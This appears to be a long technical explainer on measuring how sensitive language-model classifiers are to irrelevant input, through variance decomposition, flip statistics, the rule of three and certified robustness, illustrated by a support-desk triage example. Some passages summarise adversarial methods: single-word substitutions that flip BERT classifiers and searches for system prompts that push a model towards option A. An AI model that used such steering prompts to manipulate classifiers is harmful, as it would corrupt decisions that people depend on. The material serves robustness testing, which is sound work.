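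*TCARD* (2026) used a fractional design to test 15 optional prompt instructions on Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained exactly three of the instructions, which allows 455 combinations. The researchers ran 21 of these (4.6%) and measured accuracy on the same 200 mathematics problems each time. Each instruction appeared in about four prompts on average, so the design can give a rough ranking of the instructions. But each prompt contains only three pairs of instructions, so 21 prompts cover at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. The experiment can't show directly how the instructions in the remaining 42 or more pairs interact.

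A random design is easier to set up, and the tester can extend it at any time by drawing more combinations, but small random samples may be unbalanced by chance. The tester can also repeat the one-at-a-time sweep from several randomly chosen baselines, which Saltelli and colleagues count as a proper global method. Ten baselines would take 160 conditions. If changing "email" to "phone" adds 0.1 to the log-odds from one baseline and 1.8 from another, and the difference is larger than the noise, the label must interact with at least one other factor.

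A sensible plan for the desk is to run the 64 conditions first, then fully cross the two factors that seem to matter most. The second step takes another 16 conditions, all with fresh runs.

### Sharing out the variance

A sweep with many factors produces too many numbers to read one by one, but Sobol' indices can summarize them as shares of the variance. The first-order index of a factor Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

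To calculate the first-order index, the tester averages the score Y over all other factors at each level of the factor, then divides the variance of those averages by the total variance, Var(Y). The total index, which also includes the factor's interactions, is the average variance that remains when every other factor is held constant, divided by Var(Y).

In the phone example, the four scores have a mean of 0.50 and a variance of 0.03. The average score is 0.40 for "email" and 0.60 for "phone", and these averages have a variance of 0.01, so the source label's first-order index is one third. The preceding text also has a first-order index of one third, and the interaction accounts for the remaining third of the variance. Each factor's total index is two thirds, and the two add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

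Each factor gets a third of the variance, even though changing either one alone from the baseline has no effect, because the index averages over both levels of the other factor and the label matters a lot after a closed ticket. These shares assume that all four combinations are equally common. If only 10% of messages are labelled "phone" and 10% follow a closed ticket, independently of each other, each factor's own share falls to 9% and the interaction's rises to 82%. To get shares that describe ordinary use, a tester has to weight the levels by how often they occur.

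The sweep should include the message itself as a factor. If the label "phone" raises the score of half the messages and lowers the score of the other half by the same amount, its first-order index is zero. The label's whole effect is then an interaction with the message, and a tester who averages over messages first will miss it.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) divided the variance this way for benchmark questions altered by typing errors, padding, paraphrases and other changes. Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance between questions measures their difficulty, and the variance between versions of the same question measures sensitivity to the prompt. For some models, sensitivity to the prompt accounted for as much as half the total variance.

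That figure is an upper limit, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, because they ran each version only once. If a model answered a question correctly half the time at random, the question would add 0.25 to the variance between versions even if the wording had no effect. They also report falls in accuracy, which for Claude Opus 4.5 were 6.5 points for changes to words and 0.4 points for paraphrases. These figures are probably too high, because each comes from the most damaging change in its group.

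### When the average hides the changes

*The Illusion of Robustness*, the experiment with meaningless pseudo-words, shows most clearly why the average is not enough. Zhang and colleagues generated random strings of three to eight letters, such as "cfkywa", removed any too close to common English, and joined the rest into ten contexts of about 10,000 tokens each. They put these in front of up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard questions from many fields), and SimpleQA (questions with short factual answers). They ran eight models with no step-by-step reasoning, or as little as the model allowed.

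Each question had 20 runs with no context and two with each of the ten contexts. If sᵢ₀ is the chance of a correct answer to question i without a context and sᵢⱼ is the chance with context j, the change for that question is

Δᵢ = (1/M) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − sᵢ₀

where M is the number of contexts. Instability is the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

Instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the 10% of questions that fell most. If four questions changed by +0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, the mean change would be zero but the instability would be 0.20.

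Both measures have a noise floor. To estimate it, the researchers simulated an experiment in which context had no effect. For each question, they drew a pretend baseline and ten context groups from the same 20 no-context answers, then calculated instability and worst-tail degradation as usual. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the simulated averages from the real results. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the measured instability was 4.6 points and the noise floor was 2.2, leaving 2.4 points.

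These are some of the corrected results, in percentage points:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without context | Mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA | 41.8 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
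| GPT-4.1, HLE | 3.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

A small change in average accuracy can hide a much larger drop in the worst cases. Mistral's average fell by only 3 points, while its accuracy in the worst tenth fell by 53.2, the largest worst-tail degradation among the models tested. GPT-5.5's average moved by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, but its instability reached 4.9 points and its worst-tail degradation 12.2, as the table shows. Gemini had the highest instability, at 13.6 points, but its average accuracy rose by 8.5 points, so the change was visible in the average.

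Instability and the mean change together show how much accuracy rose and how much it fell. Rises contribute (instability + mean change)/2 to instability, and falls contribute (instability − mean change)/2. Gemini on GPQA has about 11 points of rises and 2.5 of falls, while Mistral has about 4 points of rises and 7 of falls. Instability can also be low only because accuracy was already too low to fall much, as with GPT-4.1 on HLE.

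The corrected figures are probably a little low. Noise adds a lot to the measured size of a change that is really zero but hardly anything to a large one, so subtracting the full noise floor removes too much. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the corrected instability is 1.2 points even though average accuracy fell by 2.1, and the true instability can't be smaller than the true mean change. With separate runs for choosing and measuring the worst tenth, Mistral's degradation on GPQA was 61.7 points instead of 53.2.

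Instability can also understate sensitivity because Δᵢ averages the changes over the ten contexts before discarding their direction. If one set of pseudo-words helped a question and another hurt it equally, the two changes would cancel out. With only two runs per context, the experiment couldn't measure such differences reliably. A desk that wants to know whether the choice of newsletter matters, as well as whether having one matters, needs about 20 runs for each newsletter.

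### Which questions changed?

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that testers can't find the fragile questions once and use them to test every model. The average correlation between the changes in two models was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because each model's own changes were fairly repeatable when the researchers compared one half of the runs with the other. They calculated that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have shown up as at least 0.22 on MMLU-Pro.

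Training can also alter which questions change. Gemma-4-12B's MMLU accuracy rose from 58.5% in the base version to 78.5% after instruction training, but its worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7 points. The changes in the two versions were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The desk should therefore repeat its sweep whenever it changes or retrains the model.

Context length mattered in a similar way. Even ten tokens of pseudo-words had some effect, and longer contexts generally had more, although GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped growing after 100 tokens. For GPT-5.4, the changes at 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those at 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. For GPT-5.5, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.24. The researchers probably compared every length with the same no-context runs, in which case random variation in those runs would have inflated the correlations.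 The changes after a short context are therefore a poor guide to which messages will change after a long one, which justifies testing four lengths in the desk's sweep.

Random real tokens, web pages and 20 earlier questions with answers also caused instability in GPT-5.4. The earlier questions and answers caused the most, perhaps because they resembled the task. The average correlation between context types was 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA. It was 0.70 in a small open model, where reading the label probabilities directly avoided sampling noise. Which questions change seems to depend less on the kind of text than on its length, but testing one kind still can't replace testing the others.

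Step-by-step reasoning helped more than any other intervention tested. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low cut both measures sharply and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5, while adding about 130 tokens per answer on MMLU-Pro. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step reduced its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, its worst-tail degradation fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, which makes sense because reasoning does little to help a model retrieve a fact it has failed to recall.

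The errors suggest why reasoning helps. When the pseudo-words made GPT-5.4 worse on an MMLU-Pro question, the new mistake was a faulty calculation in 62% of the answers examined. In one case, the model correctly worked out 22/2 + 9 as 20 without the context, but with it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. High reasoning effort eliminated most of these slips, although the model still sometimes misread a question or applied the wrong rule. But going from medium to high effort didn't reduce worst-tail degradation for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. If the desk's model can reason before it answers, the sweep should use the same effort setting as customers' messages will get.

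### The task decides which factors matter

The desk can't simply copy its list of factors from a study of another task. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made 17 kinds of change to texts, one kind at a time, with about 100 examples of each kind per task. GPT-4o wrote the changes and people checked them. They measured the average size of the change in correctness, which, like instability, counts improvements as well as losses. If a change altered the right answer, the model had to alter its answer too.

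Here are four of the changes and four of the six tasks. The figures are averages over eight models for the first two tasks and five for the others, all from 2025 or earlier:

| Change | Deciding whom a pronoun refers to | Finding names in a text | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a negation | 24.4% | 7.4% | 12.8% | 23.2% |
| Using names and objects from other regions | 8.2% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 10.8% |
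| Active to passive voice | 26.2% | 7.7% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Spelling errors | 5.5% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

A tester who had worked only on pronouns would probably test negation and passive sentences first, and might leave out regional names, which had the largest effect on the name-finding task. Most of the regional changes made the names easier to find, so the size of that effect needs careful interpretation. Negation changed the correct answer in about half of the pronoun examples, so many of those failures came from models that responded too little to it.

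The measure also has no baseline for how much a model's answers vary when the text stays the same. On the name-finding task, DeepSeek R1 scored at least 8% for all 17 kinds of change, including trivial ones such as adding or removing a connecting word. R1 may be sensitive to every kind of change, but a model whose answers vary between runs would produce the same pattern. Rerunning the unedited texts would have distinguished these explanations. With about 100 examples, a figure of 25% for one model has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so the broad differences between tasks are more trustworthy than the exact ranking of the changes.

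### What to report

Suppose the desk puts a newsletter of 10,000 tokens in front of each of its 300 messages and compares the scores with those for the messages alone. It also runs the messages alone a second time to measure the noise floor. Its report could begin like this:

| Measure | Newsletter added | Second run, no change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change in score | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Average size of change | 0.10 | 0.06 |
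| Flips to "urgent" | 14 | 8 |
| Flips to "not urgent" | 19 | 7 |
| Average fall in the worst tenth | 0.24 | 0.00 |

The flips show that the newsletter has an effect, even though the mean suggests it has none. About half of the flips would have happened without it. The last row again uses separate runs to choose and measure the worst tenth, which is why the second column shows zero.

The desk should break the flips down by group, because some do more harm than others. If 6 of the 19 flips to "not urgent" are messages that nearly all the staff called urgent, and the second run had none of those, the newsletter is causing the classifier to miss emergencies. Six flips among ambiguous messages would be much less alarming.

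The share of messages that flip in at least one condition grows with the number of conditions in the sweep. If a message has a 2% chance of flipping in each of 15 conditions, and the flips are independent, it has a 26% chance of flipping at least once. A report of this share should therefore also include the average flip rate per condition and the number of conditions.

The summary should come with a file that has one row per message and condition, with the score, the number of runs and the raw output. Another tester can then recalculate the results at a different threshold, or find that all six missed emergencies mention invoices.

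## What can a sweep not establish about robustness?

Suppose the support desk runs its 300 messages with the date 3 June and again with 30 June, and no decision changes. The test can't prove that the date never affects a decision, although a single flip could have disproved it.

One message on which changing a token reliably flips the decision is enough to refute the claim that the token never matters. If the classifier answers "not urgent" in 40 of 40 runs with 3 June and "urgent" in 40 of 40 with 30 June, the claim is false, whatever happens on other messages. Unchanged decisions can't prove the claim, because the decision might still flip on an untested message. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra likewise wrote around 1970 that testing software can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none.

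This asymmetry applies only to the claim that a decision never changes. Brittleness depends on how often decisions change, so one flip is weak evidence of it, and a long run of unchanged decisions is real evidence against it.

### How much zero flips can prove

Suppose changing the date flips a share q of all the desk's messages. If the tester draws n messages independently and at random, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value that makes this chance 5%:

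(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is about −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

If a test of 300 messages produces no flips, the upper limit on the true flip rate is 1%, by the statistical rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one flip more than 95% of the time.

A limit of 1% may still be too high. If the desk receives 50,000 messages a year, a 1% limit allows up to 500 changed decisions. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires testing 3,000 messages, and lowering it to 0.01% requires testing 30,000.

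A prompted classifier that varies between runs will rarely produce zero flips. With one flip in 300 messages, the upper limit on the flip rate rises to about 1.6%, and with five it rises to about 3.5%. These limits apply to the combined rate of flips from the date and from noise.

The limit also applies only to the population the tester sampled. The desk's three groups of 100 messages don't match the mix in its real queue. Suppose 85% of its real messages are clearly not urgent. Only 100 of the tested messages came from that group, so finding no flips among them limits the group's flip rate to about 3%. The overall rate could be as high as 0.85 × 3%, or about 2.6%. To claim 1%, the desk needs 300 new messages drawn at random from the whole queue.

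### Three hundred conditions on one message

A tester could instead put 300 different newsletters in front of a single message. If no decision changes, the rule of three again gives a limit of 1%, but only for newsletters of the same kind in front of that message. The result is almost no evidence about other messages.

In the extreme case, each message either flips under every condition or under none. The first condition then reveals everything about a message, and the rest repeat the same answer. Here are the limits for four ways to spend 300 runs without seeing a flip, calculated as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of messages:

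| Messages | Conditions per message | Upper limit on the flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 30 | 26% |
| 1 | 300 | 95% |

Real messages are less extreme. The intraclass correlation r measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 if two results from the same message are no more alike than results from different messages, and 1 if they are always identical. With m conditions per message, N results give about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. If ten messages are each tested under 30 conditions, the 300 results are equivalent to about 77 independent ones when r is 0.1 and about 19 when r is 0.5. A tester who sees no flips can't estimate r, because every result is the same, so the cautious choice is to count messages instead of results.

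The same problem arises if all 300 messages follow one newsletter, because the limit then covers only that newsletter. Messages can also resemble one another, for instance if 40 of them came from the same automatic alert. To put an upper limit on the overall flip rate, the desk should draw a new message and a new condition for each test. Repeating the same messages in every condition is still better for comparing conditions.

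### Averages and worst cases

A flip rate of 1% could mean that every customer runs a 1% risk, or that one customer in 100 has an account name that flips every message. The second case is much worse for that customer.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, defined two measures that help to separate these situations. A word's power to flip, κ, is the share of correctly classified sentences whose class changes when that word replaces one of the words in the sentence. The word can go in any position, and one successful position is enough. A classifier's robustness to single-word substitution, ρ, is the share of all sentence–word pairs in which no position produces a flip. It follows that

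ρ = 1 − (average κ over all words)

Suppose a vocabulary has four words. ρ is 0.75 whether one word flips every sentence and the others flip none, or each word flips a quarter of the sentences. A tester therefore needs the individual values of κ to find out whether a few words cause most of the flips.

The researchers calculated both measures exactly for BERT classifiers on two tasks by trying every word in every position. They also searched for single-word changes that kept a sentence's meaning, which κ and ρ do not require. The last row gives the share of correctly classified sentences for which that search succeeded:

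| Measure | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to single-word substitution (ρ) | 90.9% | 83.8% |
| Sentences that 95% of words can flip, at least | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Sentences that the top 0.1% of words can flip, up to | 38.7% | 49.4% |
| Sentences with a successful change that kept the meaning | 82.7% | 93.5% |

The top 0.1% of words, about 30 out of 30,000, are three or four times as powerful as the average word, but they cause few of the flips because there are so few of them. Even if each one flipped every news item, they would account for only 0.1/9.1, or about 1%, of the pairs that flip. Chandler (2025), in *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, reports that this group could account for almost half of all flips in some applications. That doesn't fit the paper's figures, and may come from confusing the share of flips with the share of sentences that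 a powerful word can flip. Nearly every word could flip some sentences, so the weakness was widespread.

A random sweep could easily have missed these flips. The news items averaged 43 words. If each pair that can flip does so at only one of the 43 positions, a random word in a random position flips the class about 0.2% of the time (9.1%/43). A tester who made 300 such substitutions would have a 53% chance of seeing no flips.

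Some of the flips counted in κ and ρ are correct, since replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" should change a review's class. The last row of the table is better evidence of a fault. People who checked a sample of the altered sentences thought that 87% of the news items and 93% of the reviews kept their original label. After adjusting for those that didn't, roughly 72% of the news items had at least one harmful single-word change, even though 91% of the sentence–word pairs were safe.

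The choice of test sentences also mattered. After Xu and colleagues retrained the film classifier to resist such changes, its estimated ρ was 99.8% on sentences from the training data but 83.1% on new reviews. Their search still succeeded on 61.8% of the reviews. Testing only on training sentences would have made the problem look almost solved. But these classifiers are small and old, and current language models may be much less sensitive to single words.

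### Searching for influential text

Sampling irrelevant text shows its typical effect, but searching can find much rarer text with a large effect. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that didn't mention the task but still changed a model's answers. A language model wrote 24 candidates, and the researchers kept the five that worked best on training questions. In each of three further rounds, the model wrote 24 variations on the best prompts. The researchers tested the final choice on separate questions, so the results don't simply reflect luck during the search.

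Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models tested, averaged 73.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks with the chosen prompts. It averaged 60.1% with the best of seven ordinary general-purpose prompting methods and 68.0% with a method that optimized its instructions for each benchmark. In another search, for prompts that make the model choose option A, the resulting prompts succeeded on 99.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 92.2% for an open instruction to pick the first answer. Some searches failed, including one for disguised prompts that make the model answer with a prime number. Those prompts worked 15.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a direct instruction.

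The paper gives no accuracy figures for randomly chosen irrelevant prompts, so it doesn't directly measure how much more a search finds than sampling does. The closest comparison uses prompts found for a different benchmark. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, OLMo-3-7B scored 49.0% with prompts found for MedQA, but 42.4% and 37.2% with prompts found for two mathematics benchmarks. This suggests the search found something specific to the task.

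Even a simple search can find effects that are far from the average. Suppose irrelevant prompts change accuracy by an average of zero points, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 96 prompts would then raise accuracy by about 7.5 points. An average effect of zero from a random sweep and a 7.5-point gain from a search would both be correct.

These prompts may not have been entirely irrelevant. One that steered the model towards option A describes a cave in which only the first breath leaves a visible cloud, and adds that the first option offered is the only one felt. The model may have picked option A because this metaphor favours the first option. When Batorski and colleagues instead searched for prompts made mostly of gibberish, the share of option A answers fell from 99.7% to 56.7%.

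The gibberish prompts raised accuracy on GPQA as much as the readable ones did, to 55.2% and 54.4% respectively. Both kinds contained a plain instruction to finish with "Final answer:" and the chosen letter, so part of the improvement may have come from the answers being easier to read.

The support desk could test 300 ordinary newsletters and put an upper bound on how often newsletters like those change a decision. That bound would not apply to a customer who wanted every message treated as urgent and kept trying new wordings until one worked.

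### What would a guarantee take?

A guarantee has to cover every input in a stated set, and the simplest way to get one is to test all of those inputs. The desk could run each of its 300 messages with all 366 possible dates, which takes 109,800 runs. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, and no decision changes, then no date in that header can change the decision on any of those 300 messages, but the result doesn't cover other messages.

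Exhaustive testing becomes impractical when more than one word can change at once. Xu and colleagues' exact calculation for news topics covered only single-word substitutions and took 197 hours on one graphics processor. With a 30,000-word vocabulary, a 43-word text has about 1.3 million single-word substitutions and about 810 billion two-word substitutions. At the same speed, testing every two-word substitution would take about 14,000 years.

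*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) uses interval bounds to avoid testing each combination of word substitutions separately. Suppose a simple classifier adds up one number per word to get the log-odds of "urgent". "Failed" and its permitted substitutes contribute between 0.7 and 1.2, "again" and its substitutes contribute between 0.3 and 0.5, and the rest of the message contributes −0.4. The log-odds must then lie between 0.6 and 1.3. Even the lower end is above the desk's threshold of 0.41, so no combination of these substitutes can change the classification. The same calculation would work for 20 words with five choices each, which have about 95 trillion combinations.

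In a neural network, the tester uses interval arithmetic to calculate a range for every number in every layer. These ranges tend to become too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 1. After many layers, the final range may include both decisions even though no substitution changes the decision for that message. A failed proof is therefore not evidence of brittleness. The method works best on models trained to keep the ranges narrow, and it needs the model's weights, which companies often keep private.

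Randomized smoothing can work without the weights, but it changes the classifier. The tester makes many copies of a text, deletes or replaces words at random in each one, classifies the copies and takes a majority vote. Suppose each copy loses each word with a probability of 0.9. Changing one word of the original can affect only the 10% of copies that keep it, so no class's share of the vote can move by more than 0.10. If d words change, the largest possible shift is 1 − 0.9ᵈ:

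| Words changed | Largest shift in the vote | Share of the vote needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | More than 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.27 | More than 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.47 | More than 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.52 | Impossible |

The tester estimates the vote from a sample, so the guarantee holds only at a stated confidence level. If all 4,000 sampled copies agree, the rule of three puts the true share above 99.9% with 95% confidence, which is enough to cover six changed words.

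However, the classifier sees very little of each text. "The invoice export failed again this morning. Can someone take a look?" has 12 words, and deleting 90% of them leaves about one. If that word is "someone", it doesn't indicate whether the message is urgent. A lower deletion rate keeps more of the message but weakens the guarantee. At 50%, changing one word could shift the vote by 0.50, so even a unanimous vote would provide no guarantee.

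*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate with text length, because longer texts can lose a larger share of their words. Its guarantee covers inserted, deleted and substituted tokens. On four text classification tasks, the average number of edits covered rose by more than 50% compared with earlier smoothing methods, while accuracy fell by no more than 2%. The median number of altered texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a text of 200 tokens, each additional edit multiplies the number of possible versions by more than a million, so an increase of 30 orders of magnitude amounts to only about five more edits.

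Each text took 5,000 runs of the underlying classifier, 1,000 to choose the class and 4,000 to calculate the guarantee. At that rate, the desk's 300 messages would take 1.5 million runs. The classifier was RoBERTa, which is tiny by current standards.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended smoothing to a prompted language model, the outdated ChatGPT-3.5. The method first shortened each text to its most important words, then replaced random words with similar ones in 1,000 copies. At 95% confidence, its guarantees covered an average of 1.58 changed words in film reviews, 3.51 in news items and 1.16 in school mathematics problems.

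These guaranteed figures are probably better read as estimates than as strict proofs. They apply to the shortened text, and a change to the original message might alter which words are kept. The proof also assumes that two texts become identical once the words that differ are hidden and filled in again. This is doubtful if the hidden words are replaced with synonyms, because "3 June" and "30 June" would then be filled in differently.

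Even a sound certificate can guarantee that a classifier ignores a change in meaning. If no single insertion can change the decision on "the export failed", the classifier will give the same answer to "the export never failed". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a proxy for preserving meaning. Smoothing might help the desk show that a date is harmless, but a guarantee that covers only a few edits is no use against a newsletter of 10,000 tokens. The guarantee also applies to the desk's real decisions only if the desk uses the smoothed classifier's vote to make them.

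### What lies outside the sweep

The desk's sweep varied the date, the source label, the header format and the preceding text. It didn't vary the customer's time zone, the language of the signature or the presence of an attachment, because nobody thought of them. It may also have missed some combinations of the factors it did include. Unlike an artificial header that keeps all the unlisted factors fixed, a random sample of real messages offers some protection, because it contains those factors in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

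The results also apply only to the version of the system that was tested, since further training can change which inputs are fragile, as it did in Gemma-4-12B. The sweep therefore no longer supports the desk's 1% limit once the provider updates the model or someone rewrites the prompt.

A change in traffic can raise the overall flip rate even if the classifier responds to each kind of message as it did before. In the earlier example, the date flips 30% of ambiguous messages and 1% of clear ones, or about 2.5% of the whole queue. If the company launches a confusing new product and the share of ambiguous messages rises to 20%, the overall rate nearly triples to 6.8% (0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 1%).

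Finally, a stable answer can still be wrong. A classifier that always answers "not urgent" passes every invariance test, with a κ of zero for every word and a unanimous result in every smoothed vote. If 10% of the desk's messages are urgent, the classifier is 90% accurate but misses every urgent message.

Huang and colleagues count a guarantee only if the classifier labels the original text correctly, to avoid rewarding stable mistakes. This helps, but the constant classifier would still score 90% on the desk's messages, however many edits the guarantee had to cover. The desk has to report accuracy separately for urgent and non-urgent messages, which would show that the classifier finds none of the urgent ones. It should also test some edits that ought to change the answer.

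A developer can also reduce flips without making the model any less dependent on the date. Suppose the desk's threshold is raised from 0.60 to 0.95. The band of starting scores that the date can flip would narrow from 0.25–0.60 to 0.81–0.95, and if fewer messages fall in the higher band, the flip rate would drop. But every urgent message with a score between 0.60 and 0.95 would then go to the ordinary queue.

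### Why sweeps are still worth running

The desk can learn most of what it needs to know without a proof. If changing the date flips 2 of 300 decisions and adding a newsletter flips 33, the desk should deal with the newsletters first. It can rank these two risks even though the sweep has surely missed others.

Sweeps are also good at catching regressions, faults that a new version introduces. Suppose 4 of the 300 messages flip under the old version, and the same 4 plus 15 others flip under the new one. If the two versions were equally sensitive, all 15 messages on which they differ would flip under the same version only about once in 16,000 comparisons. The desk could hold back the update without knowing the flip rate for all possible messages.

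A well-designed sweep can support a useful claim if the desk states the claim's limits. For example, the desk could draw 300 messages at random from its last six months of mail and replace each message's date with another chosen at random. If no decision changes, the desk can report with 95% confidence that such a date change flips fewer than 1% of decisions for this version of the classifier and this kind of mail. It should also publish how many urgent messages the classifier missed.
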